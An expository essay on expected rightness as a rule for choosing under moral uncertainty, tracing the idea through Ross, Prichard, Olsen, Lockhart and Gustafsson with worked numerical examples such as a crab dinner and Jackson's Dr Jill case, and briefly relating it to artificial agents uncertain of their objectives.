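# Expected rightness as a rule for choosing under moral uncertainty, in people and in AI systems

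## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Expected rightness is a way of choosing between acts when the agent does not know which of them morality requires. For each act, the agent scores how right or wrong it would be in each possible case, multiplies each score by the probability of that case, and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the act with the highest total. The arithmetic comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. Moral philosophers apply it to uncertainty about an act's consequences and, more controversially, to uncertainty about which moral theory is true.

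Suppose a cook has promised a friend a dinner of fresh crab, and cooking it means boiling the crabs alive. Her only alternative is to break the promise and serve a vegetable stew. She is unsure which of two moral theories is true. According to the first, only persons have moral claims, so she should keep her promise and cook the crabs. According to the second, suffering counts no matter who suffers, so boiling the crabs is a serious wrong that her promise cannot excuse. She gives the first theory a probability of 51 per cent and the second 49 per cent.

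The dinner example follows a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. In that case, someone is 49 per cent confident that the members of some species have moral standing. They can do a human being a very slight good, but doing so would massively harm those animals. Simply following the more probable theory, that the animals have no moral standing, seems reckless here, and expected rightness is one attempt to explain why.

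### Three kinds of uncertainty

The cook might be unsure of the facts. Do crabs feel pain, and for how long after they go into the pot?

She might instead be sure of the facts and of which moral theory is correct, but unsure how much weight each duty has within that theory. For example, she might accept duties to keep promises and to avoid causing suffering, but not know how important a promise must be for keeping it to justify a given amount of suffering.

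Or she might not know which theory is correct, which is her trouble in the case as described.

Philosophers usually distinguish only between empirical and moral uncertainty, and they count both doubts about the weights of duties and doubts about theories as moral. Separating these two kinds of moral doubt is convenient but imprecise, because philosophers have no agreed way of counting theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman treat two views as versions of one theory only if the views could never disagree about what to do. By that test, almost any change in the weight of a duty produces a new theory. The separation is still useful because two sets of weights for the same list of duties can plausibly share a unit of measurement, and it is much less clear that two theories with nothing in common can.

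A rule can handle one of these kinds of uncertainty and fail on another. A utilitarian can handle doubts about the nervous systems of crabs by maximising expected welfare, but that policy doesn't help with doubts about whether utilitarianism is true. The favourite-theory rule (do what the theory with the highest credence requires and ignore the others) has the opposite problem. It selects a theory, but if that theory contains only the instruction to save lives, the agent still doesn't know what to do when no available act is certain to save anyone.

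### Objective and subjective rightness

Smith's *Subjective Rightness* (2010) describes an agent who is stuck in this way. An aeroplane has hit a skyscraper, and a security guard named Pete has to tell the office workers how to get out. He thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the lifts will fail before they reach the ground, and a 50 per cent chance that people on the stairs will not escape before the building collapses. He sends the workers down the stairs. They all die, but the lifts would have kept running long enough to save them.

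Philosophers distinguish two kinds of rightness. An act's objective rightness is its moral status given all the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. Its subjective rightness is its moral status given the agent's beliefs or evidence. Pete's instruction was objectively wrong, because the other instruction would have saved everyone, but it was subjectively right, because the stairs offered a 50 per cent chance of survival and the lifts only 20.

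An act can also be objectively right but subjectively very wrong. In a companion case of Smith's, a guard with a grudge against her ex-husband sends his firm's employees to the lifts, expecting the lifts to fail, but instead saves their lives.

Smith gives the distinction two jobs. It removes the air of paradox from calling one act both right and wrong, and it gives people something to go on when they cannot tell which act is objectively right. Expected rightness belongs to the second job. It is a proposal about what makes an act subjectively right, and it leaves open what makes an act objectively right. For that an agent needs a moral theory, and four of them come up repeatedly in discussions of the rule:

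- Utilitarianism: an act is right if no alternative would produce more total welfare.
- Kantianism: an act is right if the agent could will that everyone act on its maxim, the principle behind it.
- Virtue ethics: an act is right if it displays virtues such as honesty, courage and kindness.
- Ross's view: an act is right if its net prima facie rightness, the balance of considerations for it (such as having promised) over those against it, is at least as great as that of any alternative.

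### Probability and expectation

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The cook's credence in the persons-only theory is 0.51. An evidential probability is the degree of belief that the agent's evidence justifies, which may differ from her credence. Suppose the cook has read several careful studies of pain in crabs but dismisses them because her father always boiled crabs. Her credence that crabs feel pain might be 0.1 while her evidence justifies 0.8. Dismissing the studies makes the crab dinner easier to defend if subjective rightness depends on credences, but makes no difference if it depends on evidence.

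Olsen (2015), in *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, a dissertation on the ethics of W. D. Ross, uses probabilities based on evidence. He adds that the choice matters little, since a reader who prefers credences can substitute them almost without loss. That seems right about the structure of his rules, though the two versions can still give the same person different advice. Some writers reserve "subjective" for what depends on beliefs and use "prospective" for what depends on evidence. One word can cover both if it is clear which probability is meant.

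An act's expected rightness is the sum of its possible degrees of rightness, each weighted by its probability. If an act has degree of rightness r₁ with probability p₁, r₂ with probability p₂, and so on, its expected rightness is p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ. Wrongness counts as negative rightness.

To apply this to the dinner we need scores, and the following are invented. On the persons-only theory, serving crab is mildly right (+1) and breaking the promise is mildly wrong (−1). On the theory that counts all suffering, boiling the crabs is badly wrong (−20) and serving stew is neither right nor wrong to any degree worth recording (0). Then:

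Crab: (0.51 × 1) + (0.49 × −20) = −9.29

Stew: (0.51 × −1) + (0.49 × 0) = −0.51

The stew has the higher expected rightness, even though the cook thinks it more likely than not that she ought to serve the crab. Any score below about −2.1 in place of the −20 would give the same verdict. But the calculation assumes that a point of wrongness on one theory is worth a point on the other, and nothing in either theory guarantees that. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how much an amount of rightness or wrongness on one theory is worth on another. The rule needs such comparisons when the doubt is about which theory is correct.

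In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can save five people by killing one. She divides her credence evenly between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. Whether killing has the higher expected rightness depends on whether four extra deaths are worse under utilitarianism than one forbidden killing is under the other theory. It is hard to say what could make either answer true, and some philosophers have concluded that nothing could.

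### The history of the idea

Two lines of thought lead to expected rightness, and they began with different questions.

The older of the two began with ignorance of fact. Early in the twentieth century, several British philosophers asked whether a person's duty depends on the facts or on what that person believes the facts to be. Ross at first thought it depended on the facts, but he changed his mind in 1939. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a chapter of his *Foundations of Ethics* (Ross, 1939), he credits the change to H. A. Prichard's 1932 lecture "Duty and Ignorance of Fact".

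Prichard's main argument is that we never know for certain that an act will have the effect we intend, so if duties depended on actual effects, nobody could ever know that he had any particular duty. He also gave the example of a driver coming out of a side road, who ought to slow down before the main road. On the objective view, the driver has that duty only if there is in fact traffic, so if he finds the road empty, he should conclude that he never had it, which hardly anyone believes. Prichard described such precautions as insurance taken out for someone else's benefit.

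The comparison with insurance comes close to the idea of an expectation, because insurance can be worth having against a loss that will probably never happen. But Prichard had no formula for how likely a loss must be. He conceded that in borderline cases a person could not tell whether he thought a benefit likely enough to create a duty. Taking the expectation replaces that fixed threshold with one that falls as the possible wrong becomes more serious.

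Ross then considered moral error as well as ignorance of fact. He distinguished the act that suits the circumstances as they are, the act that suits them as the agent supposes them to be, and the act that the agent thinks suits them as he supposes them to be. If the first two differ, the agent is mistaken about the facts, and if the last two differ, he is mistaken about morality. Ross decided that the agent's duty is to do the third, even if his moral opinion is mistaken. This account assumes that the agent has a moral opinion, whereas the cook is divided almost evenly between two.

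The other line began with moral doubt. Seventeenth-century Catholic theologians argued over how probable it must be that an act is permissible before one may do it, and the Jansenists were much stricter than the Jesuits. The recent debate owes most to Lockhart (2000), whose book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* adapts decision theory to moral doubt. In his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, Weatherson describes Lockhart's basic principle as doing whatever one is most confident is morally permissible. A diner who is certain that tofu is permissible and only fairly confident about sirloin should order the tofu.

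That principle doesn't account for how wrong choosing the sirloin might be. Lockhart therefore amended it so that, if rightness comes in degrees, one should maximise expected rightness instead of the probability of acting permissibly. Weatherson was unpersuaded by the whole approach. He is among the philosophers who deny that moral uncertainty affects what one ought to do.

In February 2007, Matheny (2007) asked in *Maximizing expected rightness*, a note on the website Felicifia, whether one should act on the best expectation across moral theories, given the chance that one's own theory is false. Olsen's 2015 dissertation comes out of the older debate. He begins with Ross's account of subjective rightness and repairs it by taking expectations. He then has to repair it again for people who have good reason to reject Ross's theory, which brings him to the problem Lockhart started from. He settles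 on the rule that the agent should minimise expected wrongness, which is also the subject of his article *Subjective Rightness and Minimizing Expected Objective Wrongness* (Olsen, 2018).

Most philosophers now say "expected choiceworthiness" instead of "expected rightness." MacAskill and Ord defend maximizing it in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2020), and "Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness" is the second chapter of MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). An act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory, and the expectation is taken across theories. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), uses "expected moral value" and traces a variant of the principle to Lockhart. One advantage of "choiceworthiness" is that it suggests a quantity, which an expectation needs, whereas "right" sounds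 like something an act either is or is not.

### Why the question arises for machines

People with moral doubts can manage without a rule, but someone who builds an artificial agent has less room to do so. If the builder is unsure whether the agent's objective is correct, the agent will still handle that uncertainty in some way, by design or by default. An agent that pursues its most probable objective as though it were certain is following something very like the favourite-theory rule. The obvious alternative is to weight several candidate objectives by their probabilities.

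The likeness is limited because a machine's uncertainty about its objective may be uncertainty about what its users want. That is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, and being uncertain about it need not involve doubt about which moral theory is true.

### The steps in applying the rule

Someone who wants to use expected rightness, for a dinner or for a machine, has to do the following in order:

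1. Decide whether to choose now. Ross thought that an agent should keep considering until time is nearly up or further thought would no longer improve the judgement.
2. List the available acts.
3. List the possibilities that bear on them: states of the facts, weights of the duties, and moral theories.
4. Give each possibility a probability, so that the probabilities sum to 1, and settle whether these are credences or evidential probabilities.
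5. Score how right or wrong each act would be under each possibility.
6. Put the scores on one scale, if they come from different theories.
7. Multiply each score by its probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest total, or with the lowest if the scores measure only wrongness.

An agent who is sure of a single theory can skip the sixth step, provided that the theory itself supplies a scale.

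## Scoring acts by Ross's duties and taking the expectation

Expected rightness is easiest to apply within a single moral theory, especially one that already works by adding and subtracting. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) proposed such a theory as an alternative to those of G. E. Moore and Kant.

Moore held that the right act is the one that brings about the greatest balance of good over bad. Ross imagined someone who can produce 1,000 units of good for one person by keeping a promise to them, or 1,001 units for somebody else by breaking it. On Moore's view the promise should be broken, and Ross thought this treats promises far too lightly. Kant, as Ross read him, made the opposite mistake by holding that nobody may ever break a promise. Ross thought you would be justified in missing a trivial appointment with a friend if you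 could prevent a serious accident by doing so.

### The duties and the test of objective rightness

Ross concluded that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it but doesn't settle the matter. He called considerations of this sort prima facie duties, and Olsen sets out the seven on his list:

- Fidelity: keeping one's promises, explicit or implicit.
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done.
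- Gratitude: returning services one has received.
- Justice: distributing happiness in proportion to merit.
- Beneficence: increasing other people's virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
- Self-improvement: increasing one's own.
- Non-maleficence: not harming others.

Ross did not claim the list was complete. He also thought justice, beneficence and self-improvement all came under a single duty to produce good.

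Ross admitted that the name "prima facie duty" is misleading. A prima facie duty is not a kind of duty, since doing what it favours may be wrong overall, nor is it something that merely looks like a duty at first sight. Ross compared prima facie duties to the separate forces acting on an object, which together determine how the object moves. Olsen takes them to be what philosophers now call moral reasons. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?*, a later chapter on Ross, denies that he had the concept of a moral reason but still recommends restating his views in terms of it.

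In Ross's test, the objectively right act is the one with the greatest net prima facie rightness, which is the total strength of the prima facie duties to do it minus the total strength of those not to do it.

Olsen works through both of Ross's examples. He gives one point to each unit of good, 100 points to the duty to keep the promise, and another 100 to the duty not to break it. In the first example, keeping the promise scores 1,000 + 100 = 1,100 and breaking it scores 1,001 − 100 = 901, so the agent should keep it. In the second, keeping the promise means letting someone die. Olsen scores keeping it at 100 − 1,000 = −900 and breaking it at 1,000 − 100 = 900, so the agent should break it.

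In places Ross writes as though we should simply act on the strongest duty that applies. Olsen thinks this was carelessness. Suppose a duty of strength 5 favours one act, and duties of strengths 4 and 3 favour another. The second act has more support overall, although the strongest single duty favours the first.

When we add duties up, we have to avoid counting the same consideration twice. Olsen therefore refuses to list a basic duty to produce good alongside a basic duty to produce as much good as possible, because an act that produced more good would get credit for the extra amount twice. His own tables come close to doing the same with promises, since keeping a promise scores +100 and breaking it scores −100, a difference of 200. This does no harm if whoever sets the weights knows that the promise will appear in both columns.

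### Ross's subjective version

When Ross adopted the subjective view in 1939, he kept the scoring but now held that an act is subjectively right if the agent believes that its net prima facie rightness is greater than that of any alternative. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* argues that he was wrong to put subjective rightness ahead of objective rightness. Olsen is also unconvinced by Ross's arguments for the change, but he agrees that "right" has two senses and that the subjective one needs a theory.

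Olsen considers three objections to Ross's version, from the philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Terrance McConnell. The first is that if rightness depends on what we believe, we can find out what we may do just by examining our own beliefs, which seems too easy. The second is that Hitler may have acted rightly, if he had the appropriate beliefs. The third is that someone who hasn't thought about her situation at all, and so has no beliefs about which act scores highest, has no right act available to her.

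These three results don't worry Olsen much. Many philosophers want a theory of subjective rightness that agents can always use, so they would welcome the first. Despite the other two, we can still say that Hitler's acts were objectively wrong and that some of the thoughtless person's options are objectively right.

### The case of Dr Jill

Olsen thinks Ross's version is mistaken because of a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor skin complaint. She can give him one of three drugs. Drug A will partly cure him. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

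Surely Jill should give John drug A. But she knows that A is not objectively best, because whichever of B and C is the cure would do more for him. So she doesn't believe that A has the greatest net prima facie rightness, and she doesn't believe this of B or C either. On Ross's version, therefore, no act is subjectively right for her, and she has no ground for preferring the safe drug to the two that might kill her patient.

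Choosing the act most likely to be objectively right doesn't help Jill, because that probability is one half for B, one half for C, and zero for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the case even threatens the harmless-looking principle that if you are certain you objectively ought to do something, then you subjectively ought to do it. Jill is certain that she objectively ought not to give A, so by this principle she subjectively ought not to give it either.

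Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013) reports that Fred Feldman, discussing a case with the same structure, held instead that the doctor ought to give whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason, who also finds an earlier version of the case in Donald Regan's work, disagrees with Feldman but doesn't think the example alone refutes him, because people use "right" for different purposes. If Jill later learns that blood type determines which drug is the cure, she might naturally say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. That remark is about objective rightness, so a theory of subjective rightness can allow it, but the theory must still explain why, before she learns about blood types, Jill should give A.

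### The expected-Ross rule

Olsen's first repair replaces the agent's belief about which act scores highest with each act's expected score. The formula for expected rightness stays the same. Its scores are the possible values of an act's net prima facie rightness, and its probabilities come from the agent's evidence.

According to the expected-Ross rule, which Olsen labels R4e, an act is subjectively right if its expected net prima facie rightness is at least as great as that of any alternative. For Jill he supposes that a partial cure scores 90, a complete cure 100, and killing John −500:

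Drug A: 1 × 90 = 90

Drug B: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −500) = −200

Drug C: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −500) = −200

So Jill should give drug A. This verdict hardly depends on the −500, because at even odds A has the higher expected score as long as killing John scores less than 80.

The result is more sensitive to the odds. With Olsen's scores, B would beat A if its chance of killing John fell below one in sixty. But a doctor would be reckless to accept a one-in-seventy risk of killing her patient just to turn a partial cure of a minor skin complaint into a complete one. Olsen's numbers serve their purpose of illustrating the method, but −500 is much too mild a score for a death. If we thought the risk was worth running only below one in a million, and kept the other scores the same, killing John would have to score about −10 million.

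An agent can also apply the rule one duty at a time, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Suppose you half remember promising to water a neighbour's plants, and your evidence makes it 50 per cent likely that you did. If the promise would have a strength of 40, it adds 20 to the expected score of watering them, so you can take it into account without first deciding whether you made it.

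### Where the weights come from

Ross said that, as far as he could see, no general rules could be laid down for the strengths of duties, and he borrowed Aristotle's phrase "the decision rests with perception." But he thought that the duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude have a great deal of weight, and that non-maleficence is weightier than beneficence. Olsen takes this last point to mean that if an act would do equal amounts of good and harm to others, the duty not to harm them outweighs the duty to benefit them.

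Promises are harder to compare with benefits in this way. For Ross, the strength of a promise depends on how solemn it was, how recently the agent made it, and how much it matters to the person who received it. We have no obvious way of measuring solemnity in the same units as pleasure. Olsen says that his choice of 100 for a promise is largely arbitrary, but he assumes that every prima facie duty has a precise strength and that all these strengths lie on one scale. Without such a scale, he says, adding them would be like adding a length in inches to one in centimetres.

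Ranking considerations from most to least weighty is enough for an agent who knows all the facts, if only one duty bears on each act. It is not enough once she is uncertain, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

A man has promised to help a friend move house, and keeping the promise is worth 40. On the way he passes a stranger whose car has broken down. Stopping to help would be worth 60 if nobody else is coming, and 30 if a mechanic is already coming. He thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the expected value of stopping is 45. This is more than 40, so he should stop.

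Now suppose that stopping would be worth 41 if nobody else is coming and 0 if the mechanic is on the way. The expected value of stopping is then only 20.5, so he should keep his promise. In both versions, helping a stranger whom nobody else will help is worth the most, keeping the promise comes second, and helping a stranger who doesn't need it is worth the least. The verdict reverses even though this order stays the same, so the man could not apply the rule if he knew only the order.

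The man needs less than a full set of scores, because the verdicts would stay the same if we doubled every number or added 100 to each act's score. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. In the first version, stopping might be better than keeping the promise by 20 or worse by 10. In the second, it might be better by 1 or worse by 40. At even odds, the man only has to judge which gap is bigger. At other odds, he has to weight the gaps by their probabilities. People do make such judgements, and Ross's "perception" might well include them, though he doesn't explicitly say so. A theory that only ranks acts can't supply these comparisons.

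The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if we could measure how much reason there is to bring about each outcome, it would not follow that we should maximise the expectation of that measure. We might think it right to be cautious about moral risks, in which case an outcome with twice as much reason behind it need not count twice as much in the calculation. Olsen's rule takes the expectation of the strengths themselves, so using it means assuming that we should be neither cautious nor bold about moral risks.

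We can also derive the numbers from verdicts about risky acts. If those verdicts satisfy certain conditions, a theorem guarantees that we can assign numbers so that the permissible acts are exactly those that maximise the expectation. One condition is that an act that is permissible in a set of options stays permissible when we remove some of the others. The −10 million for John's death came from a small calculation of this sort, which started with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. This method doesn't require us to measure solemnity. But numbers derived from our verdicts about risk can't justify those verdicts, though they can help us apply them consistently to new cases.

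An agent may also lack the probabilities needed to calculate an expectation. Mason describes an example of Holly Smith's in which a doctor called Harry must choose between three treatments. Each might cure his patient, but each carries a risk. At worst, the first would leave the patient without the use of a foot. The other two have worse possible outcomes, the loss of the use of the left hand for one and of the right hand for the other. Harry has no idea how likely the cures or the injuries are. A colleague who knows the probabilities tells him only that the first treatment doesn't have the best prospects. It may still seem the sensible one to choose, so the example threatens the appeal to expectations in the same way that the Dr Jill case threatened the appeal to objective rightness. Mason replies that if the best prospects depend on what the agent himself believes, the colleague has only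 told Harry which treatment isn't best given the colleague's information. This reply defends the principle, but Harry still has no probabilities to put into the formula.

### Counting only violations

The scoring so far has followed Ross in counting both what favours an act and what tells against it. In *Rossian Minimalism* (2009), Ned Markosian argues for a simpler score that leaves out what favours an act. On his theory, roughly, an act is right if no alternative would violate prima facie duties less.

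The two theories often agree. In Olsen's first promise case, keeping the promise violates no duty and breaking it is a violation of strength 100, so the agent should keep it. In the second case, keeping the promise means letting someone die, which is a violation of strength 1,000, so the agent should break the promise.

Ross's test and Markosian's theory differ on when a person must act. Olsen reports Markosian's example of a man who has promised to mow his brother's lawn by the end of the day. It is noon, and he can mow the lawn now or have lunch first. Mowing fulfils a promise and eating lunch doesn't, so by Ross's test he must mow the lawn immediately. Markosian calls this the Procrastination Problem. His own theory avoids it because having lunch first violates no duty.

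Olsen prefers to solve the problem by scoring whole courses of life instead of single acts. A life in which the man eats and then mows contains the same kept promise as one in which he mows and then eats, so he may do either. Olsen also has another reason. Suppose you ought to stand up and clap at the end of a concert. Then presumably you ought to stand up. But if standing and clapping together have the highest score, standing up considered alone does not, so it isn't obligatory by Ross's original test. Markosian's theory has the same trouble if we apply it to single acts.

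Markosian anticipated the move to whole lives and argued that it has absurd results. Someone could raise the score of her life by making and keeping thousands of trivial promises, so it seems that she ought to. Olsen responds by counting a kept promise only if the agent had already made it at the time of the decision.

Markosian also describes a walker at a fork in a path. If he goes left, a mugger will murder him, but he has no way of knowing this. Is it wrong to go left? Olsen replies that it may be objectively wrong but subjectively permissible. He adds that Markosian's theory faces the same question if the walker has promised his wife not to do anything that will get him murdered, because going left would then violate a duty without his knowing it.

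Olsen's main argument against Markosian concerns acts that violate nothing. Suppose you can bring about 1,000 units of good for other people or none, and neither act would break a promise or do any harm. Markosian's theory permits either. Or suppose you have done $1,000 of damage to someone's car by crashing into it, and you now have $1,000 that you could give either to the car's owner or to a friend. Markosian's theory again permits either, but surely you should give it to the owner.

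A defender of Markosian could add a duty not to fail to do as much good as possible, and another not to fail to compensate people as fully as possible. Olsen finds these duties contrived and points out that they bring back the Procrastination Problem. If you have lunch before handing over the $1,000, you fail, for now, to compensate the owner as fully as you could.

This seems a good reply, though one might suspect that Ross's test asks too much of people and that Markosian is right to leave them more freedom. Olsen has some sympathy with this. He considers a person who can secure either $5 for somebody else or $10,000 for himself. If only benefits to others create moral duties, Ross's test requires him to secure the $5. If benefits to himself create moral duties too, then it can be morally wrong for him to pass up a small pleasure, which is also hard to believe. Olsen instead treats the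 agent's own interests as separate, prudential considerations, so that the person may take the $10,000 but doesn't have to. But when you can do 1,000 units of good or none, your own interests are not at stake, so they can't excuse you for doing nothing.

Like Markosian's theory, the least-expected-wrongness rule that Olsen eventually adopts minimises instead of maximising. But it minimises the expected wrongness of the act as a whole, and it doesn't assume that only violations of prima facie duties make an act wrong.

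### An agent with good reason to reject Ross

In Olsen's telling, Jill accepts Ross's theory, so scoring her options by Ross's duties is natural. But the expected-Ross rule uses those scores for everyone. Olsen imagines someone who has good reason to accept Kantianism instead. This person has overwhelming evidence that, of the two acts available, only X has a maxim that everyone could act on, but Y has the greater expected net prima facie rightness. According to the rule, Y is subjectively right and X is subjectively wrong.

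In the broken-down car case, suppose the man who has promised to help his friend has studied moral philosophy for years and has excellent evidence that Kant was right and that nobody may ever break a promise. By Ross's scores, in the first version of the case, stopping for the stranger has an expected value of 45 and keeping the promise is worth 40. So the rule requires him to break the promise, although all his evidence about morality favours keeping it.

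This case is not a problem for a philosopher who, like Weatherson, denies that moral uncertainty affects what we ought to do. He could say that if Ross's theory is true, the man should do what it recommends given the evidence about mechanics and strangers, and that the man's evidence about Kant is irrelevant. But it is odd to say that evidence about morality makes no difference to what this man ought to do when evidence about drugs determines what Jill ought to do. Olsen concludes that the scores should come from whichever theory of objective rightness the agent is justified in accepting.

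## Adding a clause for each rival theory

To let the scores depend on the agent's theory, Olsen gives the rule a separate clause for each theory. He labels this version, the disjunctive rule, R4ed. An act is subjectively right if and only if at least one of the following is true:

- It maximises expected net prima facie rightness, and the agent is justified in believing Ross's theory.
- It maximises expected universalizability, and the agent is justified in believing Kantianism.
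- It maximises expected utility, and the agent is justified in believing utilitarianism.
- It maximises expected virtue exemplification, and the agent is justified in believing virtue ethics.

The list goes on, with a clause for every other theory of objective rightness that someone could be justified in accepting.

The rule gives a better answer for the student of Kant who passes a broken-down car on his way to keep a promise. The Kantian clause applies to him, rather than the Rossian one. If everyone could act on the maxim of keeping the promise but not on the maxim of stopping to help, he should keep his promise, regardless of how the two acts compare under Ross's duties.

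Each clause needs a quantity, which is welfare for the utilitarian clause and the strength of duties for the Rossian clause. The virtue clause needs a number for the honesty, courage or kindness that an act displays, and a way to weigh the kindness of a white lie against its dishonesty. It also needs probabilities, including some about the agent's own motives, since someone who gives to charity to impress the neighbours is less generous than someone who gives the same amount out of concern for the poor.

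Olsen says that notions like expected universalizability are meant to be modelled on expected utility, but he doesn't work out how. He thinks there is little point, because the rule would still be "an ugly monstrosity". He also expects many readers to distrust a theory that is just a long list of alternatives.

Ugliness alone seems a weak objection, since a long rule could still be true. But nobody can finish writing the list, because nobody knows every theory an agent might be justified in accepting. Olsen also wants his rule to explain why subjectively right acts are right, but the disjunctive rule gives one explanation for Jill, who accepts Ross's theory, and a different one for a Kantian, with no account of what the two have in common.

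### What the Kantian clause measures

On the Kantian test as Olsen states it, a maxim either passes or fails. The obvious way to take an expectation is to score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A maxim with probability p of passing then has an expected universalizability of (p × 1) + ((1 − p) × 0) = p, so maximising expected universalizability means choosing the act whose maxim is most likely to pass. According to Kantianism, an act is right exactly when its maxim passes, so a Kantian following this clause would choose the act most likely to be objectively right, which is the same policy that couldn't help Jill.

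This policy doesn't account for how serious a failure would be. Suppose a Kantian newspaper editor can print one of two stories. Printing the first carries a 5 per cent chance of breaking her promise to hide an informant's identity, in which case he will probably be murdered. Printing the second carries a 10 per cent chance of breaking her promise to let a colleague see the draft. If nothing else could make either maxim fail, the first story has an expected universalizability of 0.95 and the second 0.90. The clause therefore requires her to print the first story, even though the informant might be killed.

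A Kantian could reply that the editor's maxim already includes the risk. She would be acting on something like "run a one-in-twenty risk of a man's death for the sake of a story", and she can ask directly whether everyone could act on that. This is probably closer to how Kantians think. But then, instead of an expectation, she needs an account of which risks are acceptable, which the clause doesn't supply.

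The Kantian could instead grade the failures, so that betraying the informant counts for far more than slighting the colleague. That would give the right answer here, but the numbers would then measure how wrong each act is, and universalizability would determine only whether it is wrong at all.

### Evidence divided between theories

An agent's evidence might make Ross's theory 0.40 probable, utilitarianism 0.35 and Kantianism 0.25. Olsen doesn't say how probable a theory must be to justify belief, so we can't tell which of the three the agent is justified in believing.

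If it must be more than 0.5 probable, no clause applies to her. Since an act is subjectively right only if it satisfies some clause, nothing she can do is subjectively right.

If 0.3 is enough, two clauses apply. Suppose she faces Ross's choice between keeping a promise, which would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it, which would produce 1,001. Both acts are subjectively right, because keeping the promise satisfies the Rossian clause and breaking it satisfies the utilitarian one. This is consistent, since "right" here means permissible, but it seems too lenient. Kantianism, at least as Ross read it, also requires her to keep the promise, so the theories that require keeping it have a combined probability of 0.65, while utilitarianism favours breaking it for only one extra unit of good.

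A threshold between 0.35 and 0.40 would pick out Ross's theory for this agent, but no threshold works for everyone. If an agent gives two theories a probability of 0.4 each, either both clauses apply or neither does.

Perhaps justified belief isn't a matter of reaching some level of probability. Many philosophers deny that you are justified in believing that your lottery ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. But this makes the divided agent's position worse, because if even a very high probability can fall short of justified belief, 0.40 is unlikely to be enough.

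The rule can also go wrong when exactly one clause applies. Suppose the cook's evidence matches her credences, so the theory that only persons have moral claims is 51 per cent probable, and any probability over half is enough for justified belief. Then only that theory's clause applies to her, and only serving the crab is subjectively right, even though there is a 49 per cent chance that she is doing something terrible.

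*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025) defines expected choiceworthiness so that every theory in which the agent has some credence affects the score of every act. The disjunctive rule takes the whole score from the one theory the agent has reason to accept. The score therefore changes with that theory, but the rule never weighs one theory against another.

### The favourite-theory rule

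If we replace "justified in believing" with "finds most probable", silence and conflict both disappear, because exactly one clause applies to each agent unless theories tie. The result is the favourite-theory rule, with each theory in its expected version so that the agent can also cope with uncertainty about the facts. Under this rule, the agent who puts Ross's theory at 0.40 should keep her promise.

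Gustafsson observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already deal with moral doubt this way. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule against two standard objections in 2014.

The crab dinner illustrates one of them, that the rule takes no account of how much is at stake. Gustafsson gives a more abstract case. One act has a value of 5 according to the first theory and 1 according to the second, while the other act has a value of 4 according to both. The first act is therefore better by one unit on the first theory and worse by three on the second. The favourite-theory rule selects the first act if credence in the first theory is even slightly above 50 per cent, although the other act has the higher expected value until that credence reaches 75 per cent.

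Defenders of the favourite-theory rule reply that comparing the stakes in this way requires an exchange rate between the theories, and that any rate would be arbitrary. If they are right, the objection fails because nobody can say that more is at stake on the second theory. They see it as an advantage that their rule needs no intertheoretic comparisons.

The other objection is that the rule depends on how we count theories. Under the rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in Kantianism and 0.4 in utilitarianism should act as a Kantian. If she then notices two versions of Kantianism and gives each 0.3, utilitarianism becomes her favourite theory, although she is no more confident in it than before.

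Gustafsson and Torpman answer with their strict principle for counting views, which treats two views as separate if they might imply different choices. William MacAskill objected with the example of someone who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, but is unsure how much more. She divides her credence among many versions of prioritarianism, each less probable than utilitarianism. She then has to follow utilitarianism, even if some other act is right according to every version of prioritarianism.

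Gustafsson replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, but then there is a correct way of grouping theories, and the favourite-theory rule can adopt it. The other is that we should do whatever is most likely to be right, which leads to a value pump.

A value pump can exploit an agent who always prefers what is probably better. Suppose three theories are equally probable. The first ranks the acts A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then A is probably better than B, B is probably better than C, and C is probably better than A. An agent who starts with B will pay a little to swap it for A, a little more to swap A for C, and more again to swap C for B, so she ends up with B again and less money.

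Gustafsson's reply is clever but only partly reassuring. If the versions of prioritarianism do belong together, we still need a principle that groups them, and the one he and Torpman proposed doesn't. Until someone supplies one that does, a person who is almost certain that the worse off have priority must sometimes act as if they had no priority.

### Gustafsson's second thoughts

Gustafsson himself later found a different problem. Suppose you divide your credence equally between two theories, and you know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one. After reading it, you will have a credence of 0.6 in the theory it supports. Gustafsson lets this number vary, and 0.6 is one of the values for which the problem arises. You will then choose between a safe act and a risky one. The safe act has value 4 on both theories. The risky act has value 5 on the theory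 the paper supports and 1 on the other.

The favourite-theory rule tells you to take the risky act whichever theory the paper supports. But consider this plan before you read the paper. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so the expectations are:

Risky act each time: (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4

Safe act each time: (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 4) = 4

If the second theory is true, the figures are the same. So you know in advance that, whichever theory is true, following the rule does worse in expectation than always taking the safe act.

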